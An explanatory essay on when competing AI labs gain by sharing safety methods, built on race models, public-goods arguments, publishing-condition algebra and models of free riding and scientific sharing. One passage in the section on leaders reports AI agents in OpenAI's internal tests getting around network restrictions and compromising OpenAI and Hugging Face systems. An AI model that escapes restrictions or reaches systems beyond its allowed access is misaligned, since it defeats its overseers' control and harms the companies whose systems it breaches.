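# Sharing Safety Methods with Competitors When a Catastrophe Would Harm Everyone

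## The problem of sharing safety methods in a dangerous race

Firms and states sometimes race to build a technology that gives great advantages to whoever has it first but could also cause a catastrophe. As they do, they discover safety methods, meaning knowledge that lowers the chance of an accident at a given level of capability (how powerful the technology is). In most industries, a firm has commercial reasons to keep such a discovery to itself. Those reasons weaken when an accident at one developer would harm all of them, because each developer then has a stake in how careful its rivals are. Most research on when a developer gains by sharing its methods concerns advanced AI, where the question is now a practical one. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working with its top competitors, Anthropic and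 Google DeepMind, on steps to address AI safety issues.

Suppose an AI company, or lab, finds a change to its training procedure that makes its models much less likely to escape human control. It can publish the new procedure, share it with selected rivals, or keep it secret. In a hypothetical case, two labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab causes it is 19%. The new procedure halves the risk at any lab that uses it. If only the discoverer uses it, the combined chance falls to 14.5%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the competitor. If both use it, the chance falls to just under 10%.

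That further drop is the case for sharing. It depends on a safety spillover, the part of one developer's safety knowledge that also makes its rivals safer. The case against sharing is that the same knowledge may help a rival get ahead, which is a capability leak. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models safer but also improves their performance. A method can also leak capability less directly, by letting a developer release a system it would otherwise have held back. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between leaks that push the whole field forward and leaks that help the laggard more than the leader, a difference that matters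 a good deal to a lab in the lead.

Rivals may also respond to a safer method by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. In the example above, if the competitor pushed its systems harder until its own risk was back at 10%, the combined chance would return to 14.5%, the same as without sharing, and the competitor would be further ahead in the race.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom judged in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that being open about ways of making AI safe "seems unambiguously good", provided that developers do not reveal much else along with them. The proviso matters because sharing science and code makes a race closer. A leader with a long lead can stop for six months to build and test controls, or can run a safe system that is slower than an unsafe one. If a rival is close behind, the leader could lose first place by doing either.

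Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets the opposite result for an extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's systems along with its own. In Gan's model, the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan adds that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave out some research, and also reach foreign rivals. The leak that comes with sharing a single safety method looks more like Bostrom's case, because it narrows the gap between developers but still leaves them plenty to compete for.

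### The parts of a race model

Economists study such trade-offs with race models, which usually have four ingredients. The prize is what the winner gains over the losers if no catastrophe occurs, such as commercial leadership or a military advantage. The common loss is the harm that a catastrophe does to every developer, whoever caused it. It need not be the end of humanity. A disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology would also hit all firms equally, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Precaution is the speed or resources a developer gives up to lower the risk of an accident. The fourth ingredient is a rule for how effort affects each developer's chance of winning. Under a steep rule, the developer that is slightly ahead is certain to win, so even a small capability leak can decide the race. Gan uses a less steep rule,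 under which arriving a little earlier makes a lab somewhat more likely to take the prize.

A catastrophe that would harm everyone does not by itself make developers careful. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on the share of computing power they put into research. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield compare this kind of outcome to pollution and call it a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company acts in its own interest and safety ends up lower than the companies themselves would like.

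The usual starting point is the model of a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e, or enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a catastrophe. In the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case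 out of n in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety once µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and enmity 1, five teams settle on s = 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five, while two teams with enmity 0.5 would choose full safety.

The result changes when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team then wins, and it sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team (or at 1 if the lead is larger than e). This makes Bostrom's worry about close races precise. A capability leak that halves a lead smaller than e also halves the winner's safety level.

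Teams in this model cannot share safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues mention "sharing technologies or discoveries" only as one way to build trust and so reduce enmity. Every team gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety, and no team can discover a method that sacrifices less and pass it on. The closest substitute for sharing is to change µ, the importance of capability relative to the score a team gives up to be fully safe. If a new method halved the score that every team gives up for a given level of safety, this would be equivalent to doubling µ, and in the first version of the model the teams would double their safety, up to the maximum of 1. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the discoverer's decision about whether to share, since every team has the method from the start.

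Later models add other features but often leave out sharing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. They risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms will choose pacing, or holding capability near the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Safety progress comes from outside the game, so neither firm produces any that it could share. Gan likewise holds each lab's safety effort fixed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learnt how to minimise its risks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) does include sharing. The leader passes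 on technical discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

### Why safety knowledge is only partly a public good

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can shut other people out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give an example of each combination in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Oil is a private good, because a buyer uses it up and its owner can refuse to sell. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, because it can serve many users at once but its owner can turn others away. A stable climate is a public good, because one person's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can shut anyone out.

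The absence of an AI catastrophe is a public good because every developer benefits from it, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may therefore supply too little safety, since a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Developers may also free ride, doing less safety research because they can use others' results at no cost. Blomquist and colleagues take an exception from the economist Mancur Olson, which is that some actors have enough resources, and enough to gain, to provide a public good whatever the others do. A lab that expected to lose a great deal from a rival's accident could be in that position, and it might then share a safety method without asking for anything in return.

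A safety method fits the definition of a public good less well than the safety it produces. Many labs can use a method at once, but its discoverer can keep it secret, so it is closer to a club good until it is published. Secrecy may not last. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances such as better ways of interpreting a model's internal workings to influence the whole field eventually, even if intellectual property rules delay their spread. In a race, however, a delay of a year may be decisive.

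A rival may also lack the skill to use a published method. Some of that skill may be tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. Blomquist and colleagues note that the specialised expertise needed to put safety practices into effect is scarce and concentrated in a few institutions. Sharing expertise, unlike sharing a published paper, uses up staff time, because an engineer who spends a month helping a competitor cannot spend that month working for their own employer.

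Sharing a safety method may not help if using it makes an AI perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A rival could be given the design and understand it perfectly but still not use it, especially in a close race. A method that doesn't reduce performance is much more likely to spread. But if it also improves performance, the leader has more reason to keep it, so the methods that rivals would adopt most readily may be the ones a leader least wants to share.

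### What developers can share, and with whom

"Sharing a safety method" can mean several things. The smallest is sharing a finding about a failure, for instance that a certain kind of reward teaches models to hide their mistakes. A rival can act on this warning without learning much about how the lab builds its systems. Sharing a test goes further, because it lets the rival check its own models for the problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchange between government AI safety institutes, supports some sharing of detailed evaluation methods so that more institutes can run tests, but warns that a leak could help malicious actors draw out the abilities the tests look for.

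Developers can also share tools, such as software for running safety experiments. Bucknall and colleagues observe that general-purpose software like this could speed up capability research too, though perhaps not by much, because so much already exists. Sharing a full training recipe does the most to spread safety if rivals adopt it, but it probably also reveals the most about how a lab trains its models. Finally, developers can share staff time, which may be the only option that works when the know-how is tacit.

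Who receives a safety method matters as much as what is shared. Publication reaches every developer, including ones the discoverer has never heard of, but it also reaches hostile states and criminals, and nobody can take it back. Sharing within a closed group limits the audience. One such group is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three of its founders have used it to exchange information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. They were cooperating to protect a lead, not to share safety methods, but their exchange shows that close rivals can pass sensitive information through a shared body when they want to.

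A lab can also make a deal with a single rival. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety testing, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* recounts. Exchanges between labs may involve technical data, research findings and access to unreleased models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and all of these can be commercially sensitive. A deal with one competitor exposes this information only to that competitor, but in a race between five labs, three would still lack the method and be as dangerous as before.

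### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A researcher can use a formal model to work out exactly what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption a conclusion depends on. The model cannot determine how large the capability leak from a real method is. Gan states explicitly that the numbers in the calibration describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

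Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. An experimenter can change one rule of a simplified race at a time, but the players stand to lose a little money at most. The nuclear powers faced a real danger that threatened them all. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Cases like this show that enemies can share safety methods, but it is less clear how far they apply to AI. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, whereas explaining many AI training methods might reveal sensitive information.

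The AI labs' record is the most direct evidence about AI, but outsiders can read only what labs publish and mostly have to guess at what they hold back. It is also hard to tell from a publication whether it made any rival safer. Experts can assess methods that nobody has shared yet, but they too have to guess what a rival would do with them.

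## When a developer gains by giving a safety method away

Most race models leave out the decision to share a safety method, but simple algebra is enough to work out what that decision depends on. The numbers in the calculation below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real developer or technology.

Two developers, A and B, are racing, and A has a safety method that B lacks. A wins with probability p. Winning safely is worth V to A, where V is the prize, and losing is worth nothing. The winner deploys the technology, which causes a catastrophe with probability a if A has won and b if B has won. A catastrophe costs each developer L, the common loss. If A keeps the method secret, its expected payoff is

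p[(1 − a)V − aL] − (1 − p)bL.

If A publishes, B's accident risk falls by D, but the capability leak lowers A's own chance of winning by k. A's payoff then has p − k in place of p, and b − D in place of b. Subtracting the old payoff from the new one gives the publishing condition. A gains if

(1 − p)DL > k[(1 − a)V + (b − D − a)L].

The left side is A's gain from having a safer rival. It is the chance that B wins, multiplied by the reduction in B's risk and by the harm a catastrophe would do to A. The right side is A's loss from the leak. When some chance of winning passes from A to B, A loses that chance at the prize and faces B's accident risk in place of its own. If there is no leak, k is zero and so is the right side, so A gains from publishing as long as B has some chance of winning and would be safer with the method.

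Suppose the race is even (p = 0.5), A's accident risk is 5%, B's is 10%, and the method would cut B's risk to 6%. Suppose also that winning the prize is a gain of 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 5. The benefit of publishing is then 0.5 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.1. The bracket on the right is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, so A gains if publishing lowers its chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

In the calibration of Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. From an even start, A would have to let B gain more than five months on it to lose 10 points, which would be a large leak. Gan chose the 1.08 figure to fit an assumed research speed, not from data on real contests. If a head start mattered twice as much, A would reach its limit when B had gained less than three months.

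The result depends heavily on the size of the common loss. If each developer would lose only as much in a catastrophe as the prize is worth (L = 1), the benefit falls to 0.02, and A gains only if it loses less than about 2 points by publishing, or roughly one month in Gan's contest.

It also depends on what B does with the method. If B has only an even chance of adopting it, the expected cut in risk is 2 points instead of 4. With L back at 5, the largest leak worth accepting then falls from 10 points to 4.5. It would fall further if B responded to the method by taking more risk.

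With more than two developers, publishing can be worth much more than sharing privately with one rival. Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of winning, and the other numbers stay the same. A would gain from publishing to all four rivals even if doing so lowered its own chance of winning by up to 16 percentage points. To share the method with just one rival, A would accept a drop of only 4 points, because that rival's safety matters to A only if that rival wins, which has a 20% chance of happening.

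### Why a clear leader gains less

If A has a 90% chance of winning, B's safety matters to A only in the 10% of cases where B wins. The benefit of publishing falls to 0.1 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.02, so A gains only if the leak lowers its chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points. The contrast is less stark when the leak is measured in months, because narrowing the gap slightly barely reduces the chance of winning for a developer that is far ahead. In Gan's contest, a leader with a 90% chance could let its rival gain almost three months before its own chance fell by 2 points.

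By contrast, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would gain from publishing even if it lost that whole chance, since the break-even leak is 18 points. This is encouraging because publishing gets the laggard's method to the developer most likely to deploy the technology. But the laggard may have fewer methods that the leader lacks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between racing and pausing. The leader and the laggard would each pause if the other did too and a loss of control would be harmful enough, but their thresholds for that harm differ. At some levels of harm, the leader would pause while the laggard would still race to close the gap. A leader could therefore be more willing than its rival to slow down but less willing to give its safety methods away.

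All these figures depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues also make. But in Gan's model, a catastrophe can come from any lab and destroys what every lab has at stake, so a lead doesn't protect a lab from its rivals' mistakes.

The publishing condition can be adapted to this case. Suppose each developer's system causes a catastrophe with its own probability whether or not that developer wins, and A collects the prize only if neither system does. A then gains from publishing if

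D(pV + L) > k(1 − b + D)V.

On the left, A's whole stake replaces the chance that B wins. This stake consists of the prize A expects and the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe. A leader expects more of the prize, so it has slightly more reason than an evenly matched developer to want a safe rival.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of a catastrophe (prize = 1) | Largest leak worth accepting if only the winner can cause a catastrophe | Largest leak worth accepting if either developer can |
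|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 points | 23 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 5 | 2 points | 25 points |
| 90% | 1 | 0.4 points | 8.1 points |

A rival that gave up after losing would be less dangerous than the one in the last column, so many real races probably fall between the two. But there is recent evidence that a lab can cause an accident that reaches other companies without winning anything or even releasing a product. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was far from a catastrophe, but it came from systems still in development.

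### When losing is as bad as a catastrophe

So far, we have assumed that A loses only the prize when B wins safely. But a developer might regard a rival's victory as a harm in itself, especially if the rival is a hostile state. Let M be the harm to A of B winning safely. The benefit of publishing becomes (1 − p)D(L − M), because making B safer now replaces a catastrophe with a defeat that also harms A. When M equals L, the benefit is zero, so any leak makes publishing a mistake.

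The motive weakens well before that point. In the even race with L = 5, raising M from 0 to 2.5 halves the benefit. It also more than triples the harm from losing each point of winning chance, because losing the race is now worse. Together, these changes reduce the largest acceptable leak from 10 points to about 1.5.

M is closely related to enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where an enmity of 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. On this scale, the even race with L = 5 starts with an enmity of 0.17, and raising M to 2.5 brings it to 0.58. Bova and colleagues use the same scale. Their formula for a firm's expected payoff multiplies the part that comes from rivals winning safely by one minus the enmity, so that part disappears when enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues also mention, but do not model, enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to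 a rival's victory. Such a team would lose by making a rival safer even if nothing leaked.

Enmity of 1 may be uncommon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which states consider decisive defeat by a rival as bad as nuclear war or losing control to AI, but says this is probably unrealistic because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. The gap between losing to a rival and suffering a catastrophe is presumably wider for commercial labs, since a company that loses a market can still sell other products and its staff can find other jobs.

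### Bostrom on openness about safety and about science

The finding that a developer gains by publishing a safety method when nothing leaks is consistent with Bostrom's favourable view of openness about safety. However, Bostrom considered what would be good for the world and set aside the tactical advantages and disadvantages for particular labs.

Bostrom argues that giving outsiders access could help safety research more than other research. Developers get more objective feedback on a system's capability than on its safety, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily, and outsiders may correct this bias. Outsiders may also be more inclined to work on safety because everyone benefits from it, while people inside a lab have stronger selfish reasons to work on performance. Bostrom sees a possible exception for an unusually altruistic lab, where less conscientious outsiders could dilute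 the focus on safety, but he adds that most groups will probably think they are that exception.

Bostrom worries that sharing science and source code makes a race too close for the leader to pause. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Yet some of the work of controlling an AI might be possible only once the system is nearly finished. The more close rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one would carry on without adequate safeguards. In the publishing condition, this corresponds to a large k. A's own accident risk may also rise, since pausing would now put its lead at risk. The condition omits this effect because it treats a as fixed.

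Bostrom also argues that general openness would help safety research less than capability research, because safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway. A lab that published everything would therefore mostly speed up capability research, leaving less time to solve the safety problems before powerful systems arrived.

How much a developer loses by sharing a safety method depends on when it shares. Bostrom suggests that if dangerous AI is still far off, anything published now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A method that also substantially helps competitors build more capable AI could therefore be worth publishing early but not late. But nobody knows in advance when the final stage will begin, and a lab that keeps publishing until it has proof may by then have given away too much.

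Bostrom also warns that open development could lead labs to build similar AIs with the same flaw in their controls. Sharing a safety method could have the same effect if every lab relied on it and it had a weakness nobody had noticed. D, the improvement in a rival's safety, would then be smaller than A believed when it published the method.

### What models of scientific sharing imply

Scientists also compete to be first, but they still share a great deal. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "communist norm" for their expectation that everyone will share findings. This norm is puzzling because, under the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets all the credit. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages research groups from sharing before they have made their discovery, but that all of them could still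 accept a contract requiring everyone to share.

*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay about competition to build artificial general intelligence, applies Strevens' model to AI labs. In the model, each research programme has some probability of eventually making a discovery, spread over time. Sharing information might bring two competing programmes' discoveries forward by the same amount, shorten the time each needs by the same factor, or make each more likely to succeed. None of these changes affects a programme's chance of being first if both would eventually succeed. Sharing gives everyone a better chance of making the discovery, so everyone can gain from an agreement to share.

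The result fails if sharing helps one side more. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) models a scientist's chance of finishing a stage first as their speed divided by the combined speed of everyone working on it. By this formula, a lab working three times as fast as its only rival has a 75% chance of finishing first. If sharing doubles both speeds, the chance is still 75%. If it doubles only the slower lab's speed, the faster lab's chance falls to 60%. With the accident risks and common loss from the even race above, a developer with a 75% chance of winning could accept losing only 5 percentage points, so a loss of 15 would give it a strong reason to keep its discovery secret. Gan's result on fully open capability research avoids this problem only because it assumes that every finding helps every lab equally and at once.

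Unequal gains seem likely in practice. In Strevens' model, stronger programmes have more information to share, so a weaker programme would receive more than it gives. Strevens would accept some unfairness to keep the contract simple, because sharing equal amounts would require an agreed way to measure information. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* considers whether labs might sign anyway because none knows in advance that it is the strongest, but doubts this because leaders of successful groups tend to think their chances are better than average. Such confidence also weakens the case for publishing unilaterally. In the even race above, a developer that believed it had a 70% chance of winning would accept a leak of at most 6 points instead of 10.

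Heesen reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Strevens by letting scientists earn credit for each stage of a project. In Heesen's model, a scientist who completes a stage can publish the result or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. Publishing is rational whenever the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, or earlier stages earn relatively more. In one example, two stages are equally difficult and worth 16 units of credit each, but one scientist works three times as fast as the other. The faster scientist expects 24 units if both share, but only 23.25 by keeping the first result secret while the other shares.

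In a second example, the scientists are equally fast and each stage still earns 16 units, but the last stage takes only a third as long as the first. A scientist who withholds the first result while the other shares expects 17 units instead of 16, and both end up keeping secrets. Heesen also mentions a real case. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published an intermediate result, the theory of the laser. This encouraged other teams and may be why Schawlow and Townes lost the race to build a working laser.

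AI development looks more like the second example. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that most of the value will probably go to whoever completes the last steps, whether progress is sudden or gradual. We should therefore not expect labs to share by default, and the essay proposes a contract that covers only safety knowledge. It argues that labs with any concern for safety would be willing to sign, because they would not expect safety knowledge to change their odds of winning.

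There is a good reason to think Strevens' argument carries over to safety. In his model, sharing can benefit everyone because the project might otherwise fail, and success creates more credit to share. In Heesen's model, someone always finishes, and what one competitor gains another loses. A catastrophe is a failure for every developer, so all of them can benefit from avoiding it.

A contract matters when sharing a safety method also leaks capability. If sharing left the odds of winning unchanged, a lab would gain by publishing no matter what its rivals did, and nobody would need a contract. Suppose two evenly matched labs each have a 10% accident risk, and each has a different method that would cut the other's risk to 6%. The prize is again worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −5. If publishing lowers a lab's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, each lab gains by publishing, whatever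 the other does. If it lowers that chance by 20 points, each does better to keep its method secret, again whatever the other does. Yet if both published, the leaks would cancel out and each lab's expected payoff would rise from −0.05 to 0.17. A contract could help in this case, which is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab's best choice leaves both worse off.

Labs would also be most tempted to break the contract in this case. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* acknowledges that a lab might go back on its promise when a safety method would improve a rival's capabilities, and suggests using specially marked public statements to hold firms to their commitments. A contract limited to safety, unlike a contract to share everything, must also define what counts as safety knowledge. This is a problem because methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve both safety and performance,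 so a lab could describe its most valuable methods as capability research and keep them to itself.

Heesen's model may still apply to the people who work at a lab. A researcher can earn credit from a safety paper long before anyone wins the race, and keeps that credit after changing jobs. This could lead researchers to publish a good deal even when secrecy would benefit their employer. The incentive is probably weaker for the practical details that make a method usable. Heesen notes that scientists share much less when material is too minor or too detailed to publish, and suggests rewarding them for releasing it.

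### Private reasons to publish or keep quiet

Openness may also benefit a developer in ways unrelated to a rival's accident. Bostrom expects that researchers, especially talented young ones, prefer employers who let them show their skill, so a secretive lab may struggle to recruit. Openness also lets managers compare the lab's work with outside standards, and the lab may gain prestige from its achievements. If such benefits are worth R to A, the left side of the publishing condition increases by R. For the leader with a 90% chance of winning and L = 5, an R worth 2% of the prize would raise the acceptable leak from 2 points to 4.

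Giving knowledge away can also make something else the lab owns more valuable. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away a program and sells technical support for it. Similarly, a lab with more computing power than its rivals might publish a safety method, hoping that customers would trust AI more and buy more of it. The lab would also have some time to profit from the method before others caught up, since copying even an openly shared idea takes effort.

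A lab may also publish a safety method to influence regulation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* says that Microsoft called for rules requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition, since a company may not find safeguards worth their cost without regulation or legal liability. A lab that has published a working method gives regulators something specific to require of everyone. If they require it, the lab already complies and its competitors have to catch up.

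An accident that falls far short of a catastrophe can also harm labs by causing a backlash against the whole industry. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the incident at OpenAI had triggered many of the concerns about AI in September 2026, when an international scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to it. That month, a group of European experts proposed a strategy for Europe that included resilience to AI crises among its urgent objectives, and their proposals were not limited to OpenAI. A backlash can count in the publishing condition as a common loss that is smaller than a catastrophe but more likely. Even a lab that thought human extinction was far-fetched could therefore have a reason to help its rivals avoid embarrassing accidents.

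The main commercial reason for secrecy is that safety can be a selling point. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the usual economic argument that customers who prefer safer products will pay more for them or avoid unsafe ones. If only one lab can offer a reliable model, giving its rivals the method removes that advantage, so R is negative. The publishing condition may then fail even without a capability leak, particularly for a leader, for whom the benefit on the left is already small.

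The value of this advantage depends on whether customers can recognise a safer system. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that customers usually have little information about the expected harm from AI systems, and that complex models are hard to explain. A lab with a secret method may therefore struggle to charge more for a safer system. Publishing the method could help by letting outside experts check it, but competitors could then study it too. A lab that sells itself on safety might try to release enough to convince the experts while withholding the details rivals would need to copy the method.

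## How shared safety knowledge changes each developer's precautions

So far, we have assumed that a shared method changes only the risk at the rival that receives it. But a developer that can use its rivals' findings may also free ride by cutting its own safety research. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall whose strength depends on the combined effort of its builders. Each builder bears the cost of their own effort, but everyone in the city benefits. In Varian's model, the builder with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the wall is weaker than the builders would jointly want. Adding similar builders doesn't increase the total effort, even though there are more people to protect.

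If the builders decide one after another, the first can choose to do nothing and leave the work to the next. Total effort is then the same as or lower than if they had decided at the same time. A lab that publicly committed to a small safety team might push the work onto its competitors in the same way.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar shortfall in safety investment by a language model provider that supplies several competing firms. A race adds to the temptation to underinvest, because a developer that cuts its safety research can use the resources to get ahead, whereas a builder who shirks only saves effort.

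### A small model of free riding

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large the effect might be. Two developers each divide one unit of resources between racing, x, and safety, s. Each one's chance of winning is its own x divided by the total x. The winner deploys the technology and avoids a catastrophe with probability s plus k times the rival's s, up to a maximum of 1. The safety spillover, k, is 0 if the developers keep their methods secret and 1 if each developer's safety work is as useful to its rival as to itself. A developer receives 1 if it wins and avoids a catastrophe, and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that sharing safety methods reveals nothing that would help a rival race.

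If the rival spends s′ on safety, a developer's expected payoff is

(1 − s)/(2 − s − s′) × (s + ks′).

Suppose both developers spend the same amount, and one moves a tiny amount ε from racing to safety. Its chance of winning falls by a fraction ε/(2(1 − s)), and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises by a fraction ε/((1 + k)s). Neither developer wants to change its spending when these fractions are equal, which gives

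(1 + k)s = 2(1 − s), so s = 2/(3 + k).

With no spillover, each developer spends 67% of its resources on safety, and the winner avoids a catastrophe 67% of the time. With full spillover, each spends only 50%, but the winner benefits from both developers' safety work and always avoids a catastrophe. With half spillover (k = 0.5), each spends 57%, and the winner avoids a catastrophe 86% of the time.

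Developers cut their safety spending because the rival's knowledge makes winning more valuable. An extra unit of their own safety work still adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, but that chance is already higher, so the proportional gain is smaller. At k = 0.25, the chance would be 83% if both developers kept spending 67% on safety. Because they spend less, it is 77%, so free riding eliminates about 6 of the 17 points that sharing could have added.

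Sharing in one direction has a different result and can leave the developer that shares worse off. If A's safety work is fully useful to B but A gets nothing back, B spends only 38% of its resources on safety, while A spends 62%. The overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 67% to 85%, but A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 38% and its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.24. A loses out even though no capability leaked, because B puts the resources it saves into racing.

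### What the gain depends on

A would be more willing to share if it cared whether B won safely. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the model so far has an enmity of 1, since losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Let a safe loss be worth w instead of 0. Safety spending is then

s = 2(1 + kw)/(3 + k − w + kw).

If a safe loss is worth half as much as a win (w = 0.5), a spillover of k = 0.2 lowers the share developers spend on safety from 80% to 79%. If a safe loss is worth nothing (w = 0), the same spillover lowers it from 67% to 62.5%. Free riding is weaker in the first case because each developer's safety work also protects the value it gets from a safe loss. Sharing a little in one direction benefits A once w is above about 0.3, or enmity is below about 0.7.

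Free riding disappears for small spillovers if either developer can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Suppose the winner collects the prize only if both systems are safe, and the two risks are independent. Each developer then spends 67% on safety for any spillover k up to 0.5, because helping its rival also protects its own prize. The chance that both systems are safe rises from 44% with no spillover to 100% at k = 0.5. This is a further reason to share safety methods when a developer can cause a catastrophe without winning.

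Sharing safety knowledge helps less when a small advantage in racing does more to raise a developer's chance of winning. If that chance equals the square of the developer's spending on racing divided by the sum of all developers' squares, a full spillover lowers safety spending from 50% to 33% and raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 50% to 67%. This improvement is half as large as in the original model.

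The model also makes safety knowledge proportional to spending. Gan instead assumes that half of a lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. A lab that halved this share would still learn 85% as fast. If a rival also halved its share, a spillover of 0.17 would make up the difference. Gan's labs don't share safety knowledge, but the example shows that free riding may do little damage when safety work has diminishing returns.

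However, the small model assumes that racing is not dangerous in itself, and dropping that assumption could reverse the result. In Gan's calibration, making every lab raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a rule that slows capability research at every lab cuts it to 4%. If those numbers are even roughly right, most of the harm from free riding would come from the extra racing it makes possible. A spillover could then make a catastrophe more likely even if it left every lab with more safety knowledge.

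### Research that leaks to rivals

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary industries, where one firm's research often helps its competitors. In the standard model, which comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. One unit of a firm's research lowers its own cost of making each item by one unit and its rival's by β, where β is between 0 and 1. If the firms choose their research separately, each does

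x = (a − A)(2 − β)/(4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

Here a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the cost of making an item before any research, b is how quickly the price falls as output rises, and γ is how steeply the cost of research rises.

Under this formula, free riding can cancel the whole benefit of a spillover. Each firm's costs fall by (1 + β)x. Each firm does half as much research with a full spillover as with none, so its costs fall by the same amount in both cases. The reduction is largest at β = 0.5. Free riding does more damage here than in the small model because lower costs help the rival take customers. The small model excludes this effect by assuming that sharing leaks no capability. A safety method that also improved a rival's product would bring developers closer to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's case.

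The firms can also choose their research jointly and still compete for customers. If β is above 0.5, they then do more research than they would separately, and if it is below 0.5, they do less. When the spillover is small, one firm's research mainly takes sales from the other, so firms maximising their joint profit do less of it. For example, with bγ = 4, joint research is more than twice as large as separate research under a full spillover, but less than half as large with no spillover. In every case, the firms do less research than would be best for society because they don't count customers' gains.

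In a correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) state that separate research comes closer to the social optimum than joint research when the spillover, β, is 0.4 or less. They add that generic research tends to spill over more than applied development, and that β could reach 1 for firms with integrated laboratories.

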